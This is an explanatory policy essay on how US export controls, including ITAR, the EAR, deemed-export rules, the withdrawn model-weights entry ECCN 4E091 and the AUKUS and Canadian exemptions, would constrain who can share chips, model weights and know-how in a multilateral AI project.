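# Export controls and ITAR as limits on who can share in a multilateral AI project

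## Export controls, ITAR and the idea of a multilateral AI project

Export controls are the laws through which a government decides which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory, who may receive them, and for what use. Usually, an exporter must apply for a licence before sending a listed item abroad, and officials may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A government can also require a licence for an unlisted item when the buyer is a named company or the purpose is, say, a missile programme. *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (Wolf and Weinstein, June 2023) divides export controls into five elements: an act (exporting, re-exporting, transferring), a person who does it, a thing that moves, a recipient or use, and a purpose in security or foreign policy. The United States has considerably broader powers than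 most other countries, which, the paper adds, can legally control little more than the items on lists agreed in four international regimes.

A multilateral AI project is one that several governments sponsor and oversee together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a close equivalent, "international AGI project", which requires the governments' oversight to be meaningful. In that paper, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans can. The members of such a project would presumably want to share technology with one another. Much of it would come from American companies, so American export law would affect who could receive it.

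### The two American systems

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defence articles, defence services and related technical information. The State Department administers them under the Arms Export Control Act, and the items it controls make up the US Munitions List. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and many less sensitive items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. *Part 734* of the EAR, which sets their scope, excludes anything that the State Department controls exclusively.

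Katherine Schinasi of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the two systems in testimony to a Senate committee in September 1998. She testified after allegations that an American satellite maker had given China technology useful for missiles. Schinasi (1998) argued in *Export Controls* that the State Department may use its controls for security and foreign policy "without regard to economic or commercial interests". In her account, the Commerce Department must also weigh trade and the economy, and its system accepts greater security risk as a result. The table sets her comparison beside the present statute and lists.

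| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Department | State | Commerce, through BIS |
| Statute | Arms Export Control Act | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (in 1998, the Export Administration Act) |
| List | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Interests that officials weigh | National security and foreign policy | The same two, with trade and the economy |
| Agencies in a typical decision, 1998 | State and Defense | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
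| Destinations | All | Depends on the item and the reason for controlling it |
| Notice to Congress, 1998 | Exports above set dollar values, and all satellites | Only items controlled for anti-terrorism reasons |

In 1998, the Commerce Department handled export licence applications under fixed time limits, and applicants could expect to learn why a licence had been refused. The State Department could refuse a licence by saying only that the export was against American security or foreign policy interests, and Commerce had no role in its decisions. When agencies disagreed over a Commerce licence, a Commerce official normally made the first decision, and the dispute could then be escalated as far as the President.

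Whether State or Commerce controlled an item could determine whether it could be exported. In 1993 the United States imposed missile-technology sanctions on China. Communications satellites were not on the list of missile-related goods, but some of their parts were. According to Schinasi, State approved no exports of the satellites under its control while the sanctions applied, but satellites under Commerce's control could still be exported. Satellite makers preferred Commerce. They and Commerce argued that a satellite for civilian customers is not a munition. State and Defense replied that an item belongs on the Munitions List because of its sensitivity and military design, regardless of how the buyer intends to use it. In October 1995 the Secretary of State refused to transfer control of commercial satellites to Commerce, and the President overruled him five months later.

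ITAR still reflects the State Department's position in that argument. Under ITAR's general provisions (*22 CFR Part 120*), an article's intended military or civilian purpose does not by itself determine whether ITAR applies. So a developer could not keep a model off the Munitions List merely by pointing to its commercial customers.

Some of Schinasi's detail is out of date, but ITAR is still stricter than the EAR. Under ITAR, an exporter must get approval for every export of a defence article unless an exemption applies. Under the EAR, an item can be "subject to" the regulations and still need no licence, unless a further provision requires one for that item, destination, user or use. This makes a large difference to a project with many members, because ITAR requires an approval or an exemption for exports to each partner, while the EAR may allow a given item to go to some partners without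 a licence.

### What counts as an export

An export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so a California company that sends a file of model weights to a partner's servers in Toronto has exported it. BIS defines a re-export as the movement of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. This would happen if the Toronto partner forwarded the file to Paris or moved American chips from a Canadian data centre to a French one. American law still applies to this second transfer. ITAR also covers re-exports and adds "retransfer", which is a change of user or use inside a foreign country.

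Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a *deemed export*, even though nothing crosses a border. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person, and any entity not organised under US law. If an engineer in San Francisco walks a Brazilian colleague on a work visa through controlled training code, that is a deemed export to Brazil. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, code can be released through a conversation or a look at a screen that reveals it. The EAR's deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

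ITAR has its own deemed export rule for technical data, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (*22 C.F.R. § 120.50*). It differs from the EAR in how it treats people who have had more than one nationality. *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers, explains that the EAR consider only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR considers every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. A researcher born in China who is now solely a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. If a British laboratory shows ITAR technical data to an Indian engineer in London, that is a deemed re-export under *22 C.F.R. § 120.51*, so admitting Britain to a project does not automatically admit everyone who works in a British laboratory.

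ITAR calls the information it controls *technical data*. The definition in *§ 120.33 Technical data*, from the government's online eCFR, covers information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defence article, as well as software directly related to one. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and anything in the public domain. Instructions for retraining a neural network in a targeting system on the Munitions List are technical data, but a textbook chapter on how neural networks learn is not. The nearest term in the EAR is "technology". The EAR also exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, so a good deal of academic AI work could pass between members without a licence.

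Encryption affects whether sending a file abroad counts as an export, which matters for model weights because they are easy to move. Under the version of Part 734 current in April 2026, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard and nobody intentionally stores it in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. Anyone who hands over a key or other means of access, knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as for the contents themselves. An American company could therefore keep controlled software encrypted this way on a server in Tokyo without exporting it, but it would have to check whether it needed a licence before giving a Japanese partner the key.

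### What the members would have to share

Chips are the simplest case legally because they are physical goods. A project with data centres in several member countries would have to export chips in bulk, and would need permission for some later transfers between those countries.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are harder to take back than chips. Whoever holds them can run the model, alter it, and copy the weights at almost no cost. A government can stop supplying chips to a partner that has fallen out of favour, but it can do little about weights already on that partner's disks.

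Training know-how is more diffuse. It includes how to prepare the data, how to keep a long training run from failing, and which promising methods turned out to be useless. Some of it is in source code and internal documents. The rest is in people's heads, so they share it by talking to each other.

Hosted access means using a model over a network without receiving its weights, as when a ministry in Oslo sends a question to a server in Virginia and gets an answer back. This fits the older idea of an export least well, since the model stays where it was. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* reported that in June 2026 the White House placed export controls on Fable and Mythos, models made by the American company Anthropic.

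A shared laboratory would bring together staff of different nationalities, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign engineer could count as a deemed export. If any of the work concerned defence articles, ITAR would cover assistance as well as information, because providing a defence service also requires the State Department's approval.

### Group size and the two-level project

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that export law might limit the membership of a multilateral AI project. Their model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, whose members had free access to inventions and technical data. They think an AI counterpart would be far more feasible with few members, because negotiations would be faster, decisions would be easier, and export controls, ITAR or other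 restrictions "might" hinder the transfer of information to a larger group. They do not develop the legal point, and they are right to state it cautiously.

Their one supporting historical example is Intelsat, which struggled to get technical information about military satellite systems. They attribute this to ITAR and to Intelsat's being an international organisation. An AI project could face the same difficulty even if it had no doubtful members. If a treaty created the project as a separate body outside US law, that body would itself be a foreign person under ITAR, even with its headquarters in Washington.

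Taken literally, though, the claim about size is slightly off, because the definitions in ITAR and the EAR depend on what moves, where it goes and who receives it, not on the number of partners. Two countries sharing a defence article already need the State Department's approval or an exemption. Size matters indirectly, because each new member adds routes by which technology can move. If the United States and *n* − 1 partners all exchange the same American technology, there are *n* − 1 export routes out of the United States and (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) re-export routes from one partner to another. Five members would have 4 export routes and 12 re-export routes, while twenty would have 19 and 342. The paperwork need not grow at this rate, since one licence or agreement can cover many routes and some may need none under the EAR. But each new member also brings staff with their own nationalities and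 another government whose safeguards the United States has to trust.

Which countries join therefore matters more than how many. MacAskill and Hadshar come close to this view when they suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where they expect fewer problems with trust and information sharing. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) is a partial precedent, since it created an ITAR exemption for defence trade among Australia, Britain and the United States.

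MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a small club has a drawback, since including China and other competitors could reduce racing and the risk of war. As a compromise, they propose two levels of membership. A few founding members would negotiate first and have full access to the technology, while a wider set of countries, here called outer members, could join later with less access. The 2025 paper doesn't specify what outer members would receive, though the list of assets suggests an obvious division, with hosted access for outer members and weights and know-how for founders. Forethought's 2026 proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" specifies much more of the design.

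Export controls could delay or block transfers that the members of a multilateral AI project had already agreed on. They could also help keep technology inside the group, since a promise not to share it with outsiders is more credible when breaking that promise is an offence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives export controls this second role. It explores several institutions, including a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would build on the existing chip controls.

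The two roles are hard to separate in practice because the same licensing power serves both. Officials who can keep weights from an outsider can also keep them from an outer member whom the others have voted to promote. Unless the founding agreement and American law had settled the matter beforehand, the new founder would still need a licence from the US government after the vote.

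## When AI technology falls under arms or dual-use controls

Whether that founder would need a licence, and from which department, depends on how American law classifies what the project wants to send. Exporters usually classify their own products by checking the lists in a set order, starting with the US Munitions List, which is part of ITAR. If the item isn't there, they check the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN). If it is on neither list, they check whether the recipient or the intended use creates a licence requirement anyway. An exporter who is still unsure can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal decision on which department's rules apply.

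### Checking the lists

The Munitions List covers some items by name or description, such as guided missiles and military aircraft. It also covers some parts and software that are "specially designed" for a listed item. The definition in 22 CFR § 120.41 first covers anything whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function described in the list, along with any part or software for use in or with a defence article. It then excludes several kinds of parts and software, including software made for use with both defence articles and ordinary products, and general-purpose software made with no particular product in mind. A developer that relies on either of these exclusions needs records from the time of development to support it.

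Entries on the Commerce list are often specific. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), a law firm's guide, found no entry that broadly controls general-purpose AI software, but dozens that could cover software for a particular application. An AI system for optimising chip designs might fall under ECCN 3D001, which includes software specially designed for developing certain advanced chips. One that steers a listed unmanned submersible might fall under 8D001. BIS listed the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, after the guide came out, but has since removed that entry, so the guide's general point holds again.

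An item with an ECCN may not need a licence for some destinations. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no specific entry are called EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a licence.

The last check is on the end use and the end user. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that an American item that is not on the Commerce list is still subject to these controls. An exporter may need a licence for such an item, classed as EAR99, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in a biological weapons programme, or if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for named items.

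### A model, a weapons version and a training method

Suppose an American company trains a large language model on public text and sells it for coding and office work. The model stays off the Munitions List, even though foreign armies may well find it useful, because the company made it for general purposes and can probably show this from its records. No entry on the Commerce list covers its weights either, so the company could send them to a partner laboratory in London without a licence, unless an end-use or end-user rule applied or the government specifically restricted that company's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

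A model's output can have a different export-control status from its weights. Steptoe points out that a model could, in theory, combine unrestricted information into something detailed enough to count as controlled technology, such as instructions for a facility that makes certain chemicals. It is unclear whether a model that only recombines public material can do this, and in 2024 Steptoe found no clear guidance from BIS on when a model's output would be subject to the EAR.

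Now suppose the company fine-tunes the same model on ITAR technical data so that it can diagnose faults in a missile's guidance system. The new version is very likely under ITAR for two separate reasons. First, its purpose is to service a missile, and ITAR's definition of technical data includes software directly related to a defence article. Second, the weights may contain the missile data, and anyone who receives them might be able to extract it. Steptoe cite research in which people got models to repeat their training data. The company would also need approval before letting foreign engineers label or inspect the missile data.

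The original model does not become a munition just because someone later makes a weapons version of it, but the company has to keep the two apart. Developers can often store a fine-tune as a small separate file of changes to the original weights, so a project could share the general model widely and give the military file only to partners with approval.

An unpublished training method, such as a way to keep very long training runs from failing, is harder to classify because it is information, not a finished product. It would be technical data under ITAR if it were required to develop a defence article, but a general method for training models is not. The Commerce list mostly controls technology that is "required" for a listed item, and general-purpose models are not listed. The method is therefore probably EAR99, and the company could teach it to a Japanese engineer without a licence. The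 end-use and end-user rules still apply while the method is secret, but publishing it would take it outside the EAR.

### Helping a foreign military to use a model

ITAR also controls *defence services*. Under 22 CFR § 120.32, an American engineer provides a defence service by helping a foreign person to design, build, test, repair, modify, operate or use a defence article, even without handing over any technical data. Supplying technical data to a foreign person is also a defence service, as is training foreign military forces, formally or informally.

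These controls can apply to help with a model that is on no control list. If an American engineer helps a foreign air force connect a freely downloadable model to a fighter jet's mission computer, she is helping to modify a defence article and needs the State Department's approval. If she teaches a foreign brigade to plan attacks with the model, that could count as military training. Helping the same country's defence ministry automate its payroll would probably count as neither. Other cases are less clear. A general course on writing prompts seems harmless for procurement clerks, but less so for targeting officers who bring exercises from their own work.

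A multilateral project could run into this rule without building any weapons. Its founding agreement might let each member use the shared model for national defence, and members would then ask the project's engineers for help. The American engineers could need approval to give that help, even if every member already held the weights lawfully. This usually requires a technical assistance agreement, which the State Department must approve before the work starts. The project could limit the problem by keeping military support in a separate office, so that ordinary technical support doesn't have to wait for approval.

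### Publication, research and encryption

Some information is outside the controls, and some transfers do not count as exports. The EAR and ITAR have similar exclusions, but some of ITAR's are narrower.

| | EAR | ITAR | What a project could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | Outside the rules once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on | Outside the definition of technical data if it is in the public domain | Give all members open weights, code and papers |
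| Fundamental research | Covers results that researchers intend to publish, if they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions | Covers research at accredited American universities whose results are ordinarily published | Run joint research with open results, such as work on how to test models |
| End-to-end encryption | Not an export under the EAR's conditions on encryption and storage | A similar rule, with ITAR's own list of excluded countries | Keep backup copies of weights in a partner's data centre |

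Publication is the simplest way to share work with twenty governments, but it also shares that work with everyone else. A project meant partly to keep dangerous capabilities out of other hands could therefore publish only its less sensitive work. The State Department has also long held that, under ITAR, a person needs authorisation before putting technical data into the public domain. On that view, a developer could not free the missile-diagnosis model from ITAR by posting it online.

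The research exclusion would be easy to lose. If the members agreed that a security committee could block a paper's publication, the researchers would have accepted a national-security restriction, and the EAR exclusion would no longer cover the results. The exclusion also covers only the results of the research, not controlled technology that a company brings into it. Under ITAR, a shared laboratory in Paris or at a private company would not qualify on its own, because it is not an accredited American university.

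Encryption helps with storing and transporting controlled weights, but not with using them. A data centre in Canada could hold an encrypted copy as a backup in case of a fire in Virginia. To run the model, however, the Canadian staff would need the key, and the EAR's rule on handing over keys would then apply.

### ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights

For a time, the Commerce list contained an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. BIS created it in January 2025 as part of a larger rule on AI chips and models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The 4 in 4E091 gives the broad category, computers, and the E gives the type of item, technology.

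The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture and supporting code. An unpublished training method would therefore have stayed off the list even if the weights it produced were on it. The article also reports that BIS believed no model yet met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

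BIS excluded published weights, so the control applied only to closed models. It also excluded closed models that had used less training computation than the most powerful open one. If *C* is the number of operations used to train a closed model and *O* is the largest number used for any model with published weights, the entry could cover the closed model only if

*C* ≥ max(10<sup>26</sup>, *O*).

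The threshold could therefore rise without any decision by BIS. If a foreign company published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an American closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would drop out of the control. This makes some sense, since controlling a model achieves little when anyone can download a more capable one. But training computation is only a rough measure of capability, so a closed model trained with better methods could be more capable than the open one and still fall outside the control.

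A separate exclusion kept closed models built from open ones outside 4E091 if the additional training used no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the allowance would have been roughly 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The control also reached models trained abroad. Foreign direct product rules extend American control to certain goods made in other countries with American technology or equipment. BIS (2025) added one that brought weights produced in a foreign data centre under the EAR if they met the 4E091 criteria and the data centre used certain chips or computers subject to the EAR. The weights remained controlled after further training abroad or quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. A European laboratory that trained its own model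 with its own staff could therefore have needed an American licence to send it to another country.

Exports to every destination needed a licence unless an exception applied. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists eighteen foreign destinations for which BIS would presume approval, among them Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Elsewhere BIS would presume denial. An exception for organisations headquartered in the favoured countries came with security conditions. The recipient had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and monitor how much information could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the recipient had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined channel. A project could apply similar conditions to its own founding members, even though the rule is no longer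 in force.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded the rule and stated that it had never been enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. The new rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" to follow Executive Order 14434, and the change in terminology implies nothing about what a system can do.

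The history of 4E091 shows how quickly a control on weights can appear and disappear, but not whether one would work, because BIS never enforced it. A project that based its membership on the eighteen favoured destinations in February 2025 would have relied on a list that BIS abandoned three months later.

### What can still reach model weights

BIS could list weights again. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean finds that the government has made little use of this power for AI software. She thinks it was right to hold back because she expects many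 software controls to be ineffective.

A faster route is the temporary category 0Y521, in which the Y is replaced by the letter for the type of item. BIS can use it for an unlisted item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. A classification lasts for one year, and BIS can extend it for up to two more while it works on a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains a certain kind of neural network to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS could use the category to control a newly trained model within weeks, but it would have to describe the model precisely enough for exporters to identify the weights.

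BIS can apply end-use rules without adding new items to its control list. In May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies about training models for customers with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS would treat the supply of advanced computing for such training as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that trained a model that could support those uses might be added to the Entity List.

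The November 2026 rule can also affect the sharing of models by controlling the chips that run them. Holland & Knight explain that, under the rule's preamble, a chip exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer is supplying models to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5. This might apply to a project that let a Chinese company use its models from a data centre in Europe, even though no control-list entry covers the weights. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, because Congress had not passed a bill that would have given it clearer powers over remote access.

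### How far the multilateral lists reach

Other members would bring their own export laws, which many of them base on lists agreed in the multilateral regimes. The main list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann found that the regimes' lists could cover algorithms, training data and trained models, but that it is often unclear when they do.

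Two tests mainly determine whether AI software or technology is controlled. Software may need a licence if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology may need one if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. Wassenaar's definition of technical data includes models, formulae and tables, and Brockmann thinks this could conceivably cover AI models. As in American law, there are general exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain.

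Brockmann suggests looking at each stage of a system's development. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely be "required" for a weapon, even if the finished system is on a control list. Training data reveals more about its intended use as people select and label it. It is easier to infer that use from 50,000 infrared images of tanks, labelled by model and angle, than from a folder of miscellaneous photographs. A trained model can be more specific still. Brockmann adds that many arms makers prepare their own data or commission it, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

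The approach works least well for general-purpose models, the kind a multilateral AI project would most want to share, because they can end up in a weapon even though nothing in their training suggests that use. Catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items based on their use, partly fill this gap. In the multilateral framework, they apply to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Brockmann accepts that the lists can't cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

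States also interpret the two tests differently, so one member might require a licence for a model that another treats as ordinary software. Enforcement is difficult because officials can't inspect a file transfer the way they can a shipping container. Brockmann recommends that governments publish guidance on how they read the tests and say which uses of AI should trigger controls. He also suggests new list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. For a multilateral project, common guidance would be the most useful of these measures, and the members could agree on it without waiting for the whole Wassenaar group.

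### Should frontier models go on the Munitions List?

The American government could go much further and put the most advanced general-purpose models on the Munitions List. ITAR allows officials to add an item that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". They can place such an item in Category XXI until they amend the appropriate category, and the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation.

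There is a serious argument for listing advanced AI models as defence articles. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that such models could support the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If a model can do the work of a weapons laboratory, it seems odd to control a missile part more strictly than the model's weights. Listing would also cover know-how that 4E091 left out, because the information required to develop a defence article is technical data. An unpublished training method could then fall under ITAR along with the weights.

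But the same breadth would make ordinary commercial use very difficult. A hospital in Lyon that received the weights would need an American approval or an exemption, just as a foreign army would. Hosted access would keep the weights in the United States but might not avoid the problem, because an engineer who helped the hospital use the model would be helping a foreign person use a defence article, which is a defence service. American companies could lose much of their foreign business and the revenue that helps pay for the next model.

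A multilateral project could also lose researchers. Because ITAR counts past citizenships and American policy is to refuse defence exports to China, a Canadian scientist born in Beijing might be denied access to a model she had helped train. The same rule would apply to her colleagues in allied laboratories, which would make it hard for the project to staff even its founding institutions.

Commercial satellites offer a partial test. Congress returned them to the Munitions List in 1999, after the controversy over China, and European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites free of ITAR parts. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to Commerce. A thief can copy a model in full but not a satellite, and this strengthens the case for strict control. But a foreign developer can replace an American model without building a rocket or a factory for satellite parts. Cremean's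 doubts about software controls apply more strongly here, because ITAR would impose heavier burdens and foreign developers would still be free to publish their own models.

On balance, the case for putting general-purpose frontier models on the Munitions List is weak while narrower tools are available. A new ECCN or a temporary 0Y521 classification could require licences for nearly every country without making routine customer support a defence service. The Munitions List makes more sense for versions built for weapons, many of which ITAR probably covers already. It might also suit a model trained mainly for offensive cyber operations, because few civilian users would lose access. For a project with several governments, this approach would keep the general model available for sharing under the EAR and require State Department approval only for the military versions and related assistance.

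## Licences and exemptions that give selected allies fuller access

Most countries could receive the military version of a project's model only with the State Department's approval. Canada, Australia and Britain have exemptions from ITAR's licence requirements. These exemptions come closest to the full access founding members of an AI project would want.

### Technical assistance agreements

American companies usually get approval for a defence service through a technical assistance agreement, which is a contract with their foreign partners. Under Part 124 of ITAR, the parties must describe the defence article, the assistance and the technical data, state how long the agreement will last, and name the countries where the work and any transfers may take place. They must also accept standard clauses, one of which forbids the foreign parties to pass the data on without authorisation.

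Suppose the company with the missile-diagnosis model wants to improve it with a Norwegian research institute and a Japanese sensor maker. The agreement would name all three. It would describe the maintenance records, code and weights they may exchange, limit the work to the United States, Norway and Japan, and deal with any employees who hold other nationalities. If the institute later wanted to bring in a Danish university, move the work to a Swedish data centre or adapt the model to a second missile, the company would have to apply for an amendment and get State Department approval before the new work could start. Small administrative changes, such as a new delivery schedule, don't need approval.

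A company that helps an ally maintain a radar can list the drawings and manuals it will share at the start, but an AI laboratory often can't predict which datasets or training methods its partners will need in six months. The laboratory could ask for a broadly worded agreement, but officials may be reluctant to approve one if they can't tell what it would release.

The State Department must also notify Congress of large deals. *The trojan submarine* (Esau, 2024), an article on ITAR and the AUKUS partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, describes the rule for NATO members and close allies such as Australia. The department had to give notice 15 days before it licensed a sale to them of more than $25 million in major military equipment, or $100 million in defence articles or services.

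It isn't obvious how to value a file of model weights for this purpose. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but training the model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In its final rule on AUKUS trade, published in the Federal Register (2025), the State Department told exporters to calculate the value of each shipment, not of the whole contract. That helps a manufacturer that delivers radar parts over ten years, but not a laboratory that delivers an entire model in one transfer.

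### Waiting times and the planned general licence

In November 2026 the State Department said it would try to decide licence applications within 50 days, where practicable, instead of 60. According to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners*, the department also plans to presume approval for certain applications without administrative errors. Applications will not be approved automatically if officials miss the 50-day target. The department decided about 25,000 ITAR licences in fiscal year 2026. In 2024 Esau put the average wait at just under 40 days, which is already below the new target, and Australian and British applications were generally faster.

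Congress has set separate deadlines for licensing exports to Australia, Britain and Canada that don't qualify for an exemption. The State Department has 30 days to decide an application connected with a government-to-government agreement, and 45 days to decide any other. These deadlines don't apply to re-exports.

Even a 40-day wait could be a problem for an AI project, because a developer may replace a model within months. An agreement covering successive versions in advance would avoid a new application for each one.

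The State Department also wants to create a general licence that would approve some transfers in advance. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that on 3 December officials were still considering how to formalise it. The November announcement referred to "certain defence articles" for trusted partner governments, but did not name the governments or equipment. The licence might therefore help a defence ministry that wants a finished military model, but not a private laboratory that wants to help build one.

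Open general licences have a similar weakness. Since 2022, they have let companies re-export and retransfer some unclassified defence items within and between Australia, Britain and Canada, but Esau notes that they exclude most technical data. In its 2025 rule, the State Department rejected a suggestion to create a broader licence for AUKUS work that would include allies in NATO and the Five Eyes.

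### Canada's exemption

Canada has had an exemption since 1954. It excludes all classified items and items relating to aircraft, spacecraft, satellites and submersibles. Esau adds that transfers of technical data still require technical assistance agreements, which discourages cross-border partnerships. He cites an analysis of Canadian-American defence cooperation in which 86 per cent of transactions were for products, not services or research. The exemption therefore seems better suited to buying components than to joint development. A Canadian company might use it to receive a rugged computer for a military vehicle, but still need an agreement to help train the model that runs on it.

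The State Department has revoked Canada's exemption once, in 1999, after identifying 19 criminal cases in which people had improperly exported American items to Canada or re-exported them abroad. To regain a modified version, Canada set up the Controlled Goods Program, which enforces Canadian companies' compliance with ITAR. The United States also required Canada to screen people with dual or foreign nationality, which violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The two countries did not settle the legal problem until 2011.

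Canada's exemption remains separate from the newer one for AUKUS. When a commenter asked the State Department to bring Canada into the AUKUS arrangement, the department replied that Congress had not included Canada in that part of the law.

### The AUKUS exemption

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I concerns nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and Pillar II covers advanced technologies, including AI. The AUKUS exemption, 22 CFR § 126.7, lets eligible parties export, re-export and retransfer defence articles, and provide defence services, without a licence. It took effect on 1 September 2024, and the State Department issued the final version on 30 December 2025.

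Congress required Australia and Britain to have export controls comparable to American ones before they could receive an exemption. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a partner must control how people handle, use and pass on American military items, including intangible technology. It must also share export information with American law enforcement and make violations a crime. Congress applied seven of the nine requirements in that part of the Act to Australia and Britain. In April 2024 the State Department had still not certified the two countries (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*), but it did so in August. The United States can suspend the exemption if either country stops meeting the standard, or if suspension serves a vital American security interest.

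Individual organisations have to qualify too. Under the eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, American companies must register with the State Department, while national government departments in all three countries are eligible without joining a list. Other Australian and British organisations must become *authorised users* by accepting compliance terms and passing a check that the governments run together. More than 700 had joined by December 2025. Australian organisations can choose "partial" access, with exemptions from Australian law only, or "full" access, which adds the American exemption, according to Defence Export Controls' *Access Types* (2024).

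The § 126.7 exemption doesn't apply if any party to the transaction is ineligible. An eligible British laboratory, for example, would need another form of authorisation to send ITAR-controlled training data to an ineligible labelling company. The exemption also has no category for international organisations, so the headquarters of an AI project set up by treaty might be unable to use it, even if eligible national laboratories in the project could.

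Transfers must also be to or within the physical territory of the three countries, so a British authorised user could not use this exemption to send a controlled model to a data centre in Norway. In 2025 the State Department added a narrow exemption for items that support the three countries' armed forces on site, but it covers only items that first left the United States under a licence or other approval. The main exemption also excludes the manufacture abroad of significant military equipment and transfers valuable enough to require notice to Congress.

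Some items are ineligible even between authorised users. The Excluded Technology List, reproduced as of December 2025 in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, does not name AI. It does exclude most of the missile technology on the Munitions List, along with directly related technical data and services, so the missile-diagnosis model would probably still need a licence. It also excludes everything in Category XXI, the Munitions List's temporary category, unless the State Department's written decision on an item makes it eligible. If the United States put a general-purpose frontier model in that category, Australian and British laboratories would need licences by default.

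The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against the Excluded Technology List and found that the list would have made about 18 per cent of them ineligible for the exemption. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. It has promised to review the list every year for the first five years.

The exclusions can apply even when an American company shares no American data. A commenter on the rule described an Australian defence ministry hiring an American company to advise it on a classified system, using only Australian information. The department replied that it regulates such services partly to keep the use of American know-how consistent with American policy. A classified service for that system would need approval, but using classified information does not by itself make a service classified.

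The current § 126.7 has no record-keeping condition of its own, but ITAR's general rules still require exporters who use an exemption to record what they sent, to whom and when. They must also follow the rule requiring a standard notice of American control in the shipping documents.

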